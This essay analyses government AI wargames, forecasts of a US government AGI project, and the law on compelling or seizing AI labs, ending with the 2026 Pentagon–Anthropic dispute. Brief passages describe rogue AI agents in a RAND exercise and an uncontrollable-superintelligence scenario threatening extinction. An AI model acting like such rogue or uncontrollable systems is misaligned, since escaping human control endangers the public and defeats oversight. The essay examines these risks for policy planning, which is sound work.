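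A weakness of the proposed partnership is that one of the labs the government calls in for help may have built the rogue agents, and would then be investigating itself. Players asked for a way to establish where an AI agent came from and who owned it, but a lab that feared liability might not want officials to find out.

RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario produced much more hostility towards China. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, describes six sessions in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior security officials. In the scenario, US intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which finds and repairs flaws in software. American spies start losing access to Chinese networks as the system fixes these flaws. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications,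 and Taiwan's networks suffer severe disruption just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but does not prove that it was responsible.

Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or to use the access the United States still had before losing it. Some raised the idea of stealing the model, the reverse of the Agent-2 theft in AI 2027. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They wanted to act even though they knew little about the Chinese system and could not rule out that a third party or an AI beyond its operators' control had launched the attacks.

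The players also did not know how far comparable American models had progressed. This information should be easier to get, since the labs are under American jurisdiction and the government can ask, pay or require them to report it. Without it, a president might order a dangerous operation against a Chinese system that an American lab was about to match.

### When the company is part of the problem

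*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of ten exercises with 119 players, including senior government officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons.

Here the players debated whether the government would achieve more by restricting AI models or by pursuing the groups that might misuse them. The answer depended partly on whether they saw AI as fundamentally changing the threat of biological weapons or only adding to existing dangers. Restrictions would affect every lab with a capable model and the scientists who use it, and players recognised that they would harm research and business. Pursuing specific groups would leave the labs alone, but the government would first have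 to find those groups.

Shenk and colleagues' main findings include no settled answer. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which a government can build without any lab's consent. They also wanted to monitor the spread of such weapons and strengthen intelligence work.

Players were more suspicious of AI companies when the crisis was economic. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. Participants repeatedly warned that a few companies controlling transformative AI could resist oversight, gain political influence and concentrate wealth. Players in Intelligence Rising were often more sceptical.

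Two Moonshots and these games may differ because their designers chose different crises. A lab looks like an ally when the briefing is about China, but like a rival to the state when it is about mass unemployment. Real officials would face both problems at once. The economic report recommends that the government evaluate the most advanced AI systems itself instead of relying on what labs report. It also recommends playbooks for dealing with dominant AI firms, ranging from information-sharing to emergency intervention. This is the closest RAND's main recommendations come to compulsion, and they don't specify what an emergency intervention would involve.

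RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes another set of seven games, in which labs are targets. China exploits public anger about job losses and AI safety, and the campaign ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND recommends partnerships with developers before such a crisis, better government knowledge of their work, and credible safety commitments from the companies to win public trust.

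### No lab at the table

In all these security scenarios, officials discuss AI companies without having to deal with one. Suppose the cabinet in Two Moonshots offers the lab energy permits and classified data in return for a veto over the release of its systems. In RAND's exercise, this would go into the notes as a recommendation. If a separate team played the lab, it could accept the permits but refuse the veto, ask for legal protection first, or hint that its best researchers would leave. The officials would then have to decide how much they wanted the veto and what they would do without it.

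Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that, in Intelligence Rising, companies that bargained with officials tended to keep the final say. RAND's reports can show which terms officials would ask for, but they are a poor guide to which terms a lab would accept. The frequent calls for partnership are therefore weak evidence that a partnership would be easy to agree on.

Deception is also missing. The players in Two Moonshots knew the company might be exaggerating, but nobody in the room had a motive to mislead them. Someone playing the chief executive could show officials a successful demonstration and leave out the failures, or wait to announce a breakthrough until the government was most worried about China. RAND's players assumed that better technical staff could establish whether a lab was being honest, which may be too optimistic if the lab decides what those staff see.

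The format also makes forceful measures look less risky than they are. If a Principals Committee recommends sabotaging LING MAO, no Chinese team retaliates, and if it recommended seizing a lab, it would not face striking employees or a judge. Congress is also absent. Players do raise such risks, but only in discussion.

One RAND scenario is a partial exception. Its players act as business and civil-society leaders, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), Society Speaks' repost of RAND's summary. On that description, companies are represented but the cabinet is not, so companies and the government still do not negotiate with each other.

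*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research to set out what such leaders could do when governments are too slow. Developers could document why they consider a system safe and set up formal ways for staff to escalate warnings. Major customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business. The paper covers only steps that are feasible under existing law and market conditions. Most of these steps are voluntary, and a lab racing for AGI may be the least willing to take them.

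RAND could improve Two Moonshots by having one player act as the lab's chief executive in the second turn. That player would get a private brief on how good the system really is and which terms the company would refuse. The exercise would still fit into two hours, and RAND could compare the results with the six runs that had no such player.

### Governments without a leading lab

Most governments have no leading lab under their jurisdiction, so they could not hold the meeting that RAND simulates. On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They discussed scenarios from a background paper, partly in small groups.

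*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes five scenarios for the world in 2030, three of which involve artificial superintelligence. The scenarios combine three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are.

| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
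| AI Stall | About today's level, easier to control | Misuse by criminals and others | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | International cooperation to prevent conflict |
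| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | International cooperation to prevent its development |

Acting alone, Canada could do much of what the first two scenarios require, such as protecting its networks, controlling access to tools for making biological agents, retraining workers, and keeping AI out of certain critical decisions. In the other three scenarios, every suggested response is international. National options therefore end when AI becomes decisive, which is also when RAND's American players are choosing between supporting their lab and confronting China.

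Hyperpower also shows how differently a leading lab looks from outside the United States. An American cabinet might count a single controllable superintelligence in an American company as a success. The Ottawa report treats sole control by anyone as a danger, and recommends checks within companies, within countries and between them. The company-level checks would stop a chief executive and a few allies from taking control of the AI, but Canada has no obvious way to impose them on a lab in California.

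The same difficulty affects the report's most ambitious recommendation, that no one anywhere should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process has judged the risk tolerable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota accept that avoiding the worst risks will probably take cooperation among all the governments with jurisdiction over the most advanced companies. If those governments are unwilling, they want other governments to lay the groundwork for agreements that the leading powers could join later.

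That is a realistic but weak role for a country like Canada. Its value depends on the US and Chinese governments changing their minds, perhaps after a frightening incident, and then wanting a text that somebody has already drafted.

The exercise is better evidence of what a group of Canadian officials and experts was willing to discuss in early 2025, including superintelligence within five years, than of choices officials made under pressure. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say participants raised some of the recommendations and could comment on a draft, but the final report does not necessarily reflect everyone's views. They also chose the five scenarios partly to draw attention to neglected risks.

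In exercises that RAND ran with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France, the situation fell between the American and Canadian ones. Players acted as cabinet members whose government had backed and funded an AI developer. Criminals were using the developer's model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a national asset. The players had no reliable way to test the model, so they had to depend on the developer's own risk assessments, which might be biased.

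Having a national champion therefore gave these governments influence that Canada lacks, but also a reason not to use it. One lesson from the sessions was that governments can use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information. They would do best to demand it when they sign the funding agreement, since they have more to lose by confronting the company later.

### Why officials act faster here

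Government teams in Intelligence Rising usually respond late, while RAND's players soon discuss sabotage, shutdowns and emergency support. Much of this contrast comes from how fast time passes in each game. Two hours of RAND's Robot Insurgency cover about a week, so a team that argues for ten minutes loses most of a day. In Intelligence Rising, where a minute of play represents more than three weeks, the same argument takes eight months.

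RAND's exercises also remove most of what delays a real government. The crisis is the only item on the agenda, the right people are already in the room, their staffs have prepared the options, and no election is approaching. Players have to recommend something before the session ends, but they never have to carry it out. When players in Two Moonshots wanted an aggressive response, carrying it out would have required the government to bypass its normal processes, a source of delay that the exercise does not simulate.

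Even so, some groups were slow. The European officials spent time debating whether the cyberattacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. In the Societal Warfare games, players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time to be useful. These delays are more informative than the quick decisions elsewhere, because the exercises were designed to produce a response.

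Players in Cyber Surprise pressed for action against a Chinese system, while those in Robot Insurgency asked for a line of communication to Beijing once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible. Both groups had two hours, so the time limit does not explain the difference, which came largely from what the designers had told them about the enemy. In Two Moonshots, where everyone heard the same story, players differed because of their own beliefs about AGI.

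The two sets of exercises also examine different periods. Intelligence Rising follows governments through the years when they could still prepare, which they mostly fail to do. RAND's exercises start after that failure and assume that governments will make policy in response to incidents. Players then ask for the technical staff, lab contacts, agreed thresholds and written plans that an earlier government should have provided. A leading lab would have to deal with a cabinet that can be slow for years and then very quick in the week after an attack.

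## Situational Awareness and the forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness predicts that the US government will take charge of the country's most advanced AI work within a few years, in an effort he calls The Project. RAND's players, in contrast, asked for partnerships with the labs but never had to say what those partnerships would become as AI grew more powerful.

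Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until it fired him in April 2024. He then launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund gives him a financial reason to want people to expect AGI soon, but less reason to predict a government takeover, which could hurt investors in the labs.

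### Why a start-up could not keep superintelligence

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says his main claim is about what will happen, not what should happen, but he spends most of the chapter arguing that private control would be dangerous.

Aschenbrenner's most important reason for a government project is security, which he considers sufficient on its own. He thinks a private company probably could not stop Chinese intelligence from stealing its model weights if the theft were China's top intelligence priority. Protecting the weights would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, secure workplaces and government protection of the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, also describes the labs as badly exposed to espionage, but warns that a national project would be hard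 to set up and secure.

He also objects to leaving superintelligence under the command of one chief executive. He expects it to be the most powerful weapon in existence at first, and thinks the head of a private lab could plausibly use it to overthrow the government. He says the labs' own governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested.

Aschenbrenner also considers the decisions somebody would have to make during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI. In his example, safety measurements are ambiguous and delaying the next training run by three months might help, but according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. AI 2027 later gave its Oversight Committee much the same choice. Aschenbrenner doubts that companies under commercial pressure would choose well. He accepts that regulation might be enough if AI developed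 slowly, but not if the situation changed every week.

A company also could not form an alliance of democracies or stop hostile states from building superintelligence. Aschenbrenner wants Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, including Britain, to join the project. Other countries would share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own.

### What brings the government in, and when

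For these arguments to support a forecast, officials have to come to share them. Aschenbrenner expects this to happen as scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that AGI is close. Frightening demonstrations would speed this up, for instance if an AI helped a novice make a biological weapon or hacked critical systems by itself. So would the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American labs. His dates are approximate and overlap:

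| Date | What Aschenbrenner expects |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI brings large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and outperforms people with PhDs at solving problems |
| 2026/27 | Washington becomes fearful and asks whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The Project gets under way, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site |
| 2027/28 | AI agents begin to automate software engineering and other office work widely |
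| 2028/29 | The intelligence explosion is under way |
| By 2030 | Superintelligence exists |

Aschenbrenner's opening summary puts the government project in 2027/28, so as of October 2026 it is too early to call the forecast wrong. All his dates depend on rapid technical progress. Two months after the essays appeared, Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

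Aschenbrenner cites the response to COVID-19 as a precedent for his view of the government. Officials dismissed the virus in early 2020, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 per cent of GDP. This shows that Congress can spend quickly in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that the government would merge rival companies, since it did not merge the vaccine makers.

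The other precedent is the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, but the resulting committee achieved little at first. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000. Even after Britain concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, the full American effort did not start until December. If Washington became alarmed in 2026/27 and again took about two years to act, The Project would not start until 2028 or 2029, when Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion. He admits that the government will probably be late and clumsy, and that stepping in at the end would be far more chaotic than doing so earlier.

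### A contractor more than a seized company

Aschenbrenner thinks the government's relationship with the labs could resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, he does not expect the army to employ the labs' researchers, though he allows that it might. The labs, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture through defence contracts, and the labs would "voluntarily" merge into it. Aschenbrenner himself puts the word in quotation marks, which suggests that refusing would not be easy.

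In *Situational Awareness*, Congress would approve trillions of dollars for the project and act as a check on it. *Situational Awareness* suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, because Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project. Companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period was over, just as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

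The government project would be a public-private partnership, which companies might join under pressure. The merger is the least developed step, and Aschenbrenner leaves its details for "another day". His precedent is the voluntary commitments that labs made to the White House in 2023, but those left the companies independent, whereas a merger would require them to give up control of their most valuable work. AI 2027 tries to fill this gap with committee seats, the Defense Production Act and executives who choose not to sue.

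### Control that grows measure by measure

Two months after *Situational Awareness* appeared, Cheng and Katzke (2024) argued in *Soft Nationalization* that a single government project was unlikely. They expect the government to add controls one at a time as its security concerns grow, and to take ownership only as a last resort.

They list 13 sets of measures, each running from mild to severe. Government involvement in management, for example, runs from official advisers to a joint management committee, seats on the company's board and, finally, the appointment of executives. AI 2027's Oversight Committee corresponds to the second step, and its officials briefly consider the fourth when they discuss replacing OpenBrain's chief executive. Government shareholding runs from a minority stake, through a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions, to a complete buyout.

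Three invented scenarios show how the government might combine these measures:

- In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of leading American researchers. The government restricts where key researchers can work and travel, puts permanent liaison officers in the labs and funds joint research.
- In 2029, intelligence reports reveal that China has gained a lead in autonomous weapons. The government requires security clearances, takes seats on the labs' boards and makes the labs put substantial resources into military AI.
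- In 2035, a biotechnology start-up's AI makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses. The government buys the company, pays its shareholders and bans similar private research.

The only company the government takes over is a biotechnology start-up, which would be much cheaper to buy than Google or Microsoft. Cheng and Katzke present the three scenarios as illustrations and do not claim that any of them is likely.

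They give several reasons to expect the government to stop short of owning the labs. Policymakers believe that competition gave America its lead. Several of the labs' parent companies are worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business. The government could also get most of what it wants for national security by controlling particular uses of AI.

A reader who commented on *Soft Nationalization* objected that these legal and economic obstacles matter only while AI looks like an ordinary technology, and that a government truly afraid of superintelligence would find a way around them. The reply was that owning a lab is different from controlling it, and that officials would probably try milder measures as their concern grew over two to five years. This is convincing if progress is gradual, but the government might have no time to find out which measures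 worked if superintelligence came within months of the first serious alarm.

Cheng and Katzke disagree with Aschenbrenner less than it first appears. They say he predicts the nationalisation of all leading AI research, but the version he prefers would allow private companies to work under contract. The clearer disagreement is about whether the government will bring the labs together in one project or supervise them separately.

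"Soft nationalisation" is also very broad. Another reader pointed out that it covers government contracts and some kinds of oversight, which most people would not call nationalisation. Almost any increase in government involvement would therefore seem to confirm the prediction. Even so, the account fits how things looked in mid-2026, when The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* judged that soft nationalisation had begun but formal nationalisation was not close.

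The Cairo Review expects the government first to seek information about the labs' work, then to seek a say in what they release, and then to build their systems into military and intelligence work. In its forecast, a takeover becomes a serious option only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs. It adds two possible triggers to Aschenbrenner's list: the government may discover a major advance too late, or the armed forces may come to depend on a private company's model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 had already raised the problem of dependence.

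### The commission's "Manhattan Project-like" programme

The idea reached Congress in November 2024 through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

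The recommendation is less of a state takeover than it sounds. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, which puts orders for them at the front of a supplier's queue. It doesn't call for a merger, a secret site or a change of ownership. It most closely resembles the start of AI 2027, when the Pentagon buys from OpenBrain under a high-priority contract.

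The commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy, according to a news report quoted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The unanimous vote shows that the Manhattan Project had become a respectable comparison in Washington, but the commissioners may not have wanted the government to run the labs.

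### A forecast of 34 per cent

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, held a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy to estimate the probability of a government project (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*). The experts' previous employers included the Pentagon, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

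The workshop used the IDEA method ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Participants first made private forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They then saw each other's answers under pseudonyms, studied historical data, discussed their disagreements and made final forecasts. The organisers averaged these without asking the group to agree.

The question concerned the first "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading research teams progress ten times as fast on algorithms and new model designs. In principle, judges could test this by comparing one week of work by a team using the new system with ten weeks of work by a team using no AI released after 2022. The judges would not know which team produced which results.

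A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop developing the system and acquired the finished model so it could decide how to use it. A project would not qualify if the president received daily reports and could halt training but the government did not acquire the model.

Participants gave an average probability of 34 per cent that a government-led project would build the first AIR-10, assuming that someone in the United States built it by the end of 2035. The forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the policy experts 40. Participants also gave ranges that they were 90 per cent confident would contain an ideally informed forecaster's answer. On average, these ran from 11 to 61 per cent.

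| Form of project | Probability | Definition | An objection from participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | The government coordinates two or more labs | Rival companies may work together badly |
| Single contractor | 9% | One private lab willingly signs a contract and builds the system | The government would have to pick a winner |
| Government lab | 4% | One government lab does the whole project | Government labs are far behind in talent and compute |
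| Nationalisation | 4% | One private lab starts the project and one government lab finishes it | Staff may resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | The government forces one private lab to build the system | Labs are already trying to build it |

Historical data suggested a higher figure. Anderson-Samways and Delaney classified 35 American innovations and found that the government had led 78 per cent of very expensive projects, but only 23 per cent of important past advances in AI. A simple model that weighted their five categories equally put the chance of a government-led AIR-10 at 59 per cent. Eight participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but most changes were small, so participants seem to have thought that AI differed from most of the earlier projects. Several mentioned the government's preference for private development and the risk that AIR-10 would arrive before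 officials had organised anything.

The result is the considered opinion of only 11 people, and it predates the events of 2026. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a government project only a 13 per cent chance at about the same time, but their question was about "transformative AI", which may be a different milestone.

### What the forecast implies for stories of seizure

Nationalisation and legal compulsion together account for 7 of the 34 percentage points, or about a fifth, while consortia and single contractors account for about two-thirds. Participants therefore expected even a government-led project to rely mainly on cooperation. Aschenbrenner calls a government project inevitable, but participants gave 14 per cent to a consortium, the form closest to his merged project.

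On the participants' figures, the probability that the government takes over or compels a lab to build the first AIR-10 is between 7 and 25 per cent. The 7 per cent figure leaves out some cases in which the government seizes a lab. The workshop counted any project with two or more labs as a consortium, even if the government had nationalised one of them or forced them to merge. A company that the government seized before the project began would count as a government lab. If every consortium and government lab involved force, the total would be 25 per cent.

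The government might also act after the first AIR-10 exists. Three participants thought it was more likely to acquire a powerful system once somebody had built it, and two thought the same about nationalising a company. One expected labs to pass the AIR-10 threshold without attracting government attention.

Many stories of government control are set in this later period. When the government creates the Oversight Committee in AI 2027, OpenBrain already has Agent-4, which speeds up research far more than tenfold. The workshop's definition would count Agent-4 as privately developed, so a low forecast for a government-led AIR-10 is weak evidence about whether such a committee is plausible. The forecast is stronger evidence against stories in which the government seizes a lab early and then builds the decisive system itself.

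### Does the Manhattan Project comparison hold?

The comparison has several weaknesses, starting with funding. No private market could have paid for an atomic bomb, so the government faced little competition from investors. The AI industry, by contrast, has more than $1 trillion in private funding, according to Cheng and Katzke. One workshop participant doubted that the government would spend enough to compete with the leading companies. But the state can offer things that investors cannot, such as protection from foreign spies and relief from some legal risks. Another participant noted that a consortium might need coordination more than public money.

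The B-29 bomber, one of Aschenbrenner's own historical examples, is a better comparison. Boeing built it for the military during the Second World War and remained a private company, even though the programme cost more than the Manhattan Project. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* prefers a comparison with the 2020 programme in which the government funded private companies to develop COVID-19 vaccines. That comparison suits a government that wants to speed up several companies' work, but it is less helpful if the government wants to keep most people from getting the resulting product, as it might with superintelligence.

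Staffing is another difficulty, because researchers who object to working for the government can resign, and some might join a competitor or go abroad. Strict security rules would also exclude some foreign researchers, although the Manhattan Project relied heavily on immigrants such as Fermi.

The companies would find it harder to leave. According to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the government could act without Congress to stop a lab from moving money, equipment or model weights abroad. That would keep the weights in the country but would not force employees to keep working. Cheng and Katzke's more extreme measures include travel bans and compulsory employment, but people working under such rules may do as little as possible. Employees would probably lose bargaining power once AI systems did most of the research, so a government that waited would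 face less resistance from them but have less time to make the systems safe.

The United States also has several leading labs, whereas the Manhattan Project had no domestic competitors to absorb. Four workshop participants expected this to favour a consortium, because the government would not want to choose one company over the others. Two thought the companies' rivalry would make cooperation difficult. Aschenbrenner sees the rivalry as a reason to merge the labs, since separate companies may be afraid to slow down for safety. But after a merger, the government would lose the independent second opinion that a competing lab provides in the AI Futures Project's rival-labs scenario.

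The hardest problem is concentrated power. Aschenbrenner thinks the constitution, the courts and the armed forces' habit of refusing illegal orders are safer than a chief executive's judgement. He points out that the US military could already seize power and that these institutions have prevented it.

But some of those protections depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the lab's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president whose AI systems had replaced soldiers and officials would not need their cooperation either. Government control would put the systems under a lawful commander, but it would not by itself keep people in positions where they could disobey.

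A government project would therefore need new checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts that could block the project from training new models or giving existing ones wider permissions. Staff would have a protected way to dispute safety decisions, and the project would plan how to respond if insiders tried to seize power. Congress would have to give the board legal authority before the project had much momentum, which would be difficult if the government stepped in as late as Aschenbrenner expects.

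## Compulsion and seizure: the law and the events of 2026

Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and the American takeovers in Intelligence Rising all assume that a president who wanted to direct or take over a leading lab could find a way to do it. American law supports only part of this assumption. The President has strong powers over what a company sells to the government and how quickly, but weak powers over who owns it. In 2026 the government also used some less familiar powers against Anthropic, a leading lab and the developer of the Claude models, so the scenarios and wargames can now be compared with real events.

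### What the Defense Production Act allows

Scenarios in which the government compels a lab to act usually rely on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed at the start of the Korean War. Three of its seven original titles remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Title I lets the President make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and other financial help to expand production. Title VII, among other things, lets him obtain information from businesses.

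*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Title I of the Act combines a modest power with a very broad one. Under the modest one, the priority power, government orders come first. If a lab's servers are full and both the Pentagon and a bank are waiting, the lab has to serve the Pentagon first, with the same product that everyone else gets. Officials use this power regularly, and its legality is well established. The broader power lets the President make a company accept a contract it does not want, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, so its limits are largely untested.

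President Biden used the Defense Production Act's information power in an executive order, since rescinded by President Trump, that made AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The order makes it harder for a lab to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but requiring a lab to report on a model is a much smaller demand than requiring it to hand the model over.

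Lawyers disagree about whether the government can force a company to supply something it does not already make. Some agencies believe it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress should have stated this power clearly if it meant to grant it, and did not do so. The regulations partly support him, since a company may normally refuse an order for an item it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

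If the Pentagon wants Claude without the contract clauses that forbid certain uses, it can argue that the model stays the same and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic can answer that it sells no such version to anyone. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably tilts this argument towards the government.

If the Pentagon instead wants Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks, the result looks much more like a new product. Government lawyers could point out that the DPA's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But courts have become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from vague wording, and Anthropic could argue that forcing it to train different values into a model violates its freedom of speech. The nearest precedent is from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock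 iPhones and a magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests. The FBI relied on a much weaker statute than the DPA, so the government would have a better chance against a lab.

A demand about contract terms is easier to defend in court than a demand for retraining, but it may be less useful. A lab that loses the argument over contract terms would hand over a model still trained to refuse some tasks. To get a model without those refusals, officials would have to win the case about retraining, or obtain the weights and retrain the model themselves.

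It is also unclear whether the law allows AI 2027's plan to move competitors' data centres to OpenBrain. A data centre is a facility, so the government could argue that it may reserve computing time there for OpenBrain, much as it once directed copper to some manufacturers and away from others. A forced sale is harder to justify, because "allocate" does not clearly mean transferring ownership. The President would also have to find that the material is scarce and essential, and that he could not otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Advanced chips might pass that test during a race with China.

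| Demand on a lab | Basis in the DPA | Legal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Report on training and safety tests | Title VII, information | Used by the Biden administration |
| Serve the government first | Title I, priority | Well established |
| Drop limits on use from the contract | Title I, allocation | Disputed, perhaps leaning to the government |
| Retrain the model | Title I, compelled contract | Disputed and weaker |
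| Give computing time to a competitor | Title I, allocation of facilities | Untested |
| Transfer ownership | None clearly in force | Very weak |

Scenarios tend to treat the Defense Production Act as permanent, but most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a draft stopgap law that included an extension, and Trump invoked the Act on 22 October to support oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Congress therefore seems to have renewed the powers, though several neighbouring provisions in the draft last only until 11 December. A president who wanted to merge the labs in late 2027, as in AI 2027, would need Congress to have kept the powers in force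 until then.

Congress may narrow the Defense Production Act. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but limit the priority powers in Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president can declare a national emergency without Congress's approval, so the limit would probably not stop one who was determined to act against a lab.

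### Why ownership is harder to take

The leading case on seizure is Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and a steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave Truman this power. Courts still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has not addressed it, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will.

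Truman had more statutes to choose from than a president has today. The original DPA had a title, "Authority to Requisition", which his government did not use because it considered the procedure too slow. Congress let that title lapse on 30 June 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2024). A lab's lawyers could argue that Congress granted this power and then let it expire, which would place a seizure in or near Jackson's weakest category. The Selective Service Act still lets the President take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. But it covers goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear programme, and a general-purpose model with millions of civilian users hardly fits that description.

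Congress could pass a new law at any time. Youngstown is therefore a serious obstacle to a president who acts alone, but not to the project Aschenbrenner expects, which Congress would fund.

The government must also pay for what it takes, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the state takes private property for public use. A temporary takeover can count. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses at a coal mine that it had controlled for a few months. A leading lab would cost far more. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The Pentagon's budget request for all DPA activities in 2027 was about $30.4 billion, or roughly 2 per cent of that valuation. In AI 2027 the government avoids this problem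 only because the merged companies accept token payments for their compute and nobody sues.

Researchers might also leave a seized lab, whereas the steel mills kept running under Sawyer because the union called off its strike. The DPA's priority power expressly excludes contracts of employment, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. The government could take the weights and the computers, but it would have to persuade the researchers to stay.

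These obstacles support the extra checks that Intelligence Rising puts on American takeovers, at least when a president acts without Congress. They do not establish how often those checks should succeed.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. Customers could not use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the appeals court's opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon originally agreed to these terms.

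In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. That month, the military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. By late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work, which left Anthropic isolated.

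Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept or risk losing the company's contract. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, by Grantham-Philips for the Associated Press, reports that officials also warned they might label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the DPA. The last two threats are hard to reconcile, because a DPA order assumes that national defence depends on Claude, while the supply chain label means that using Claude is dangerous.

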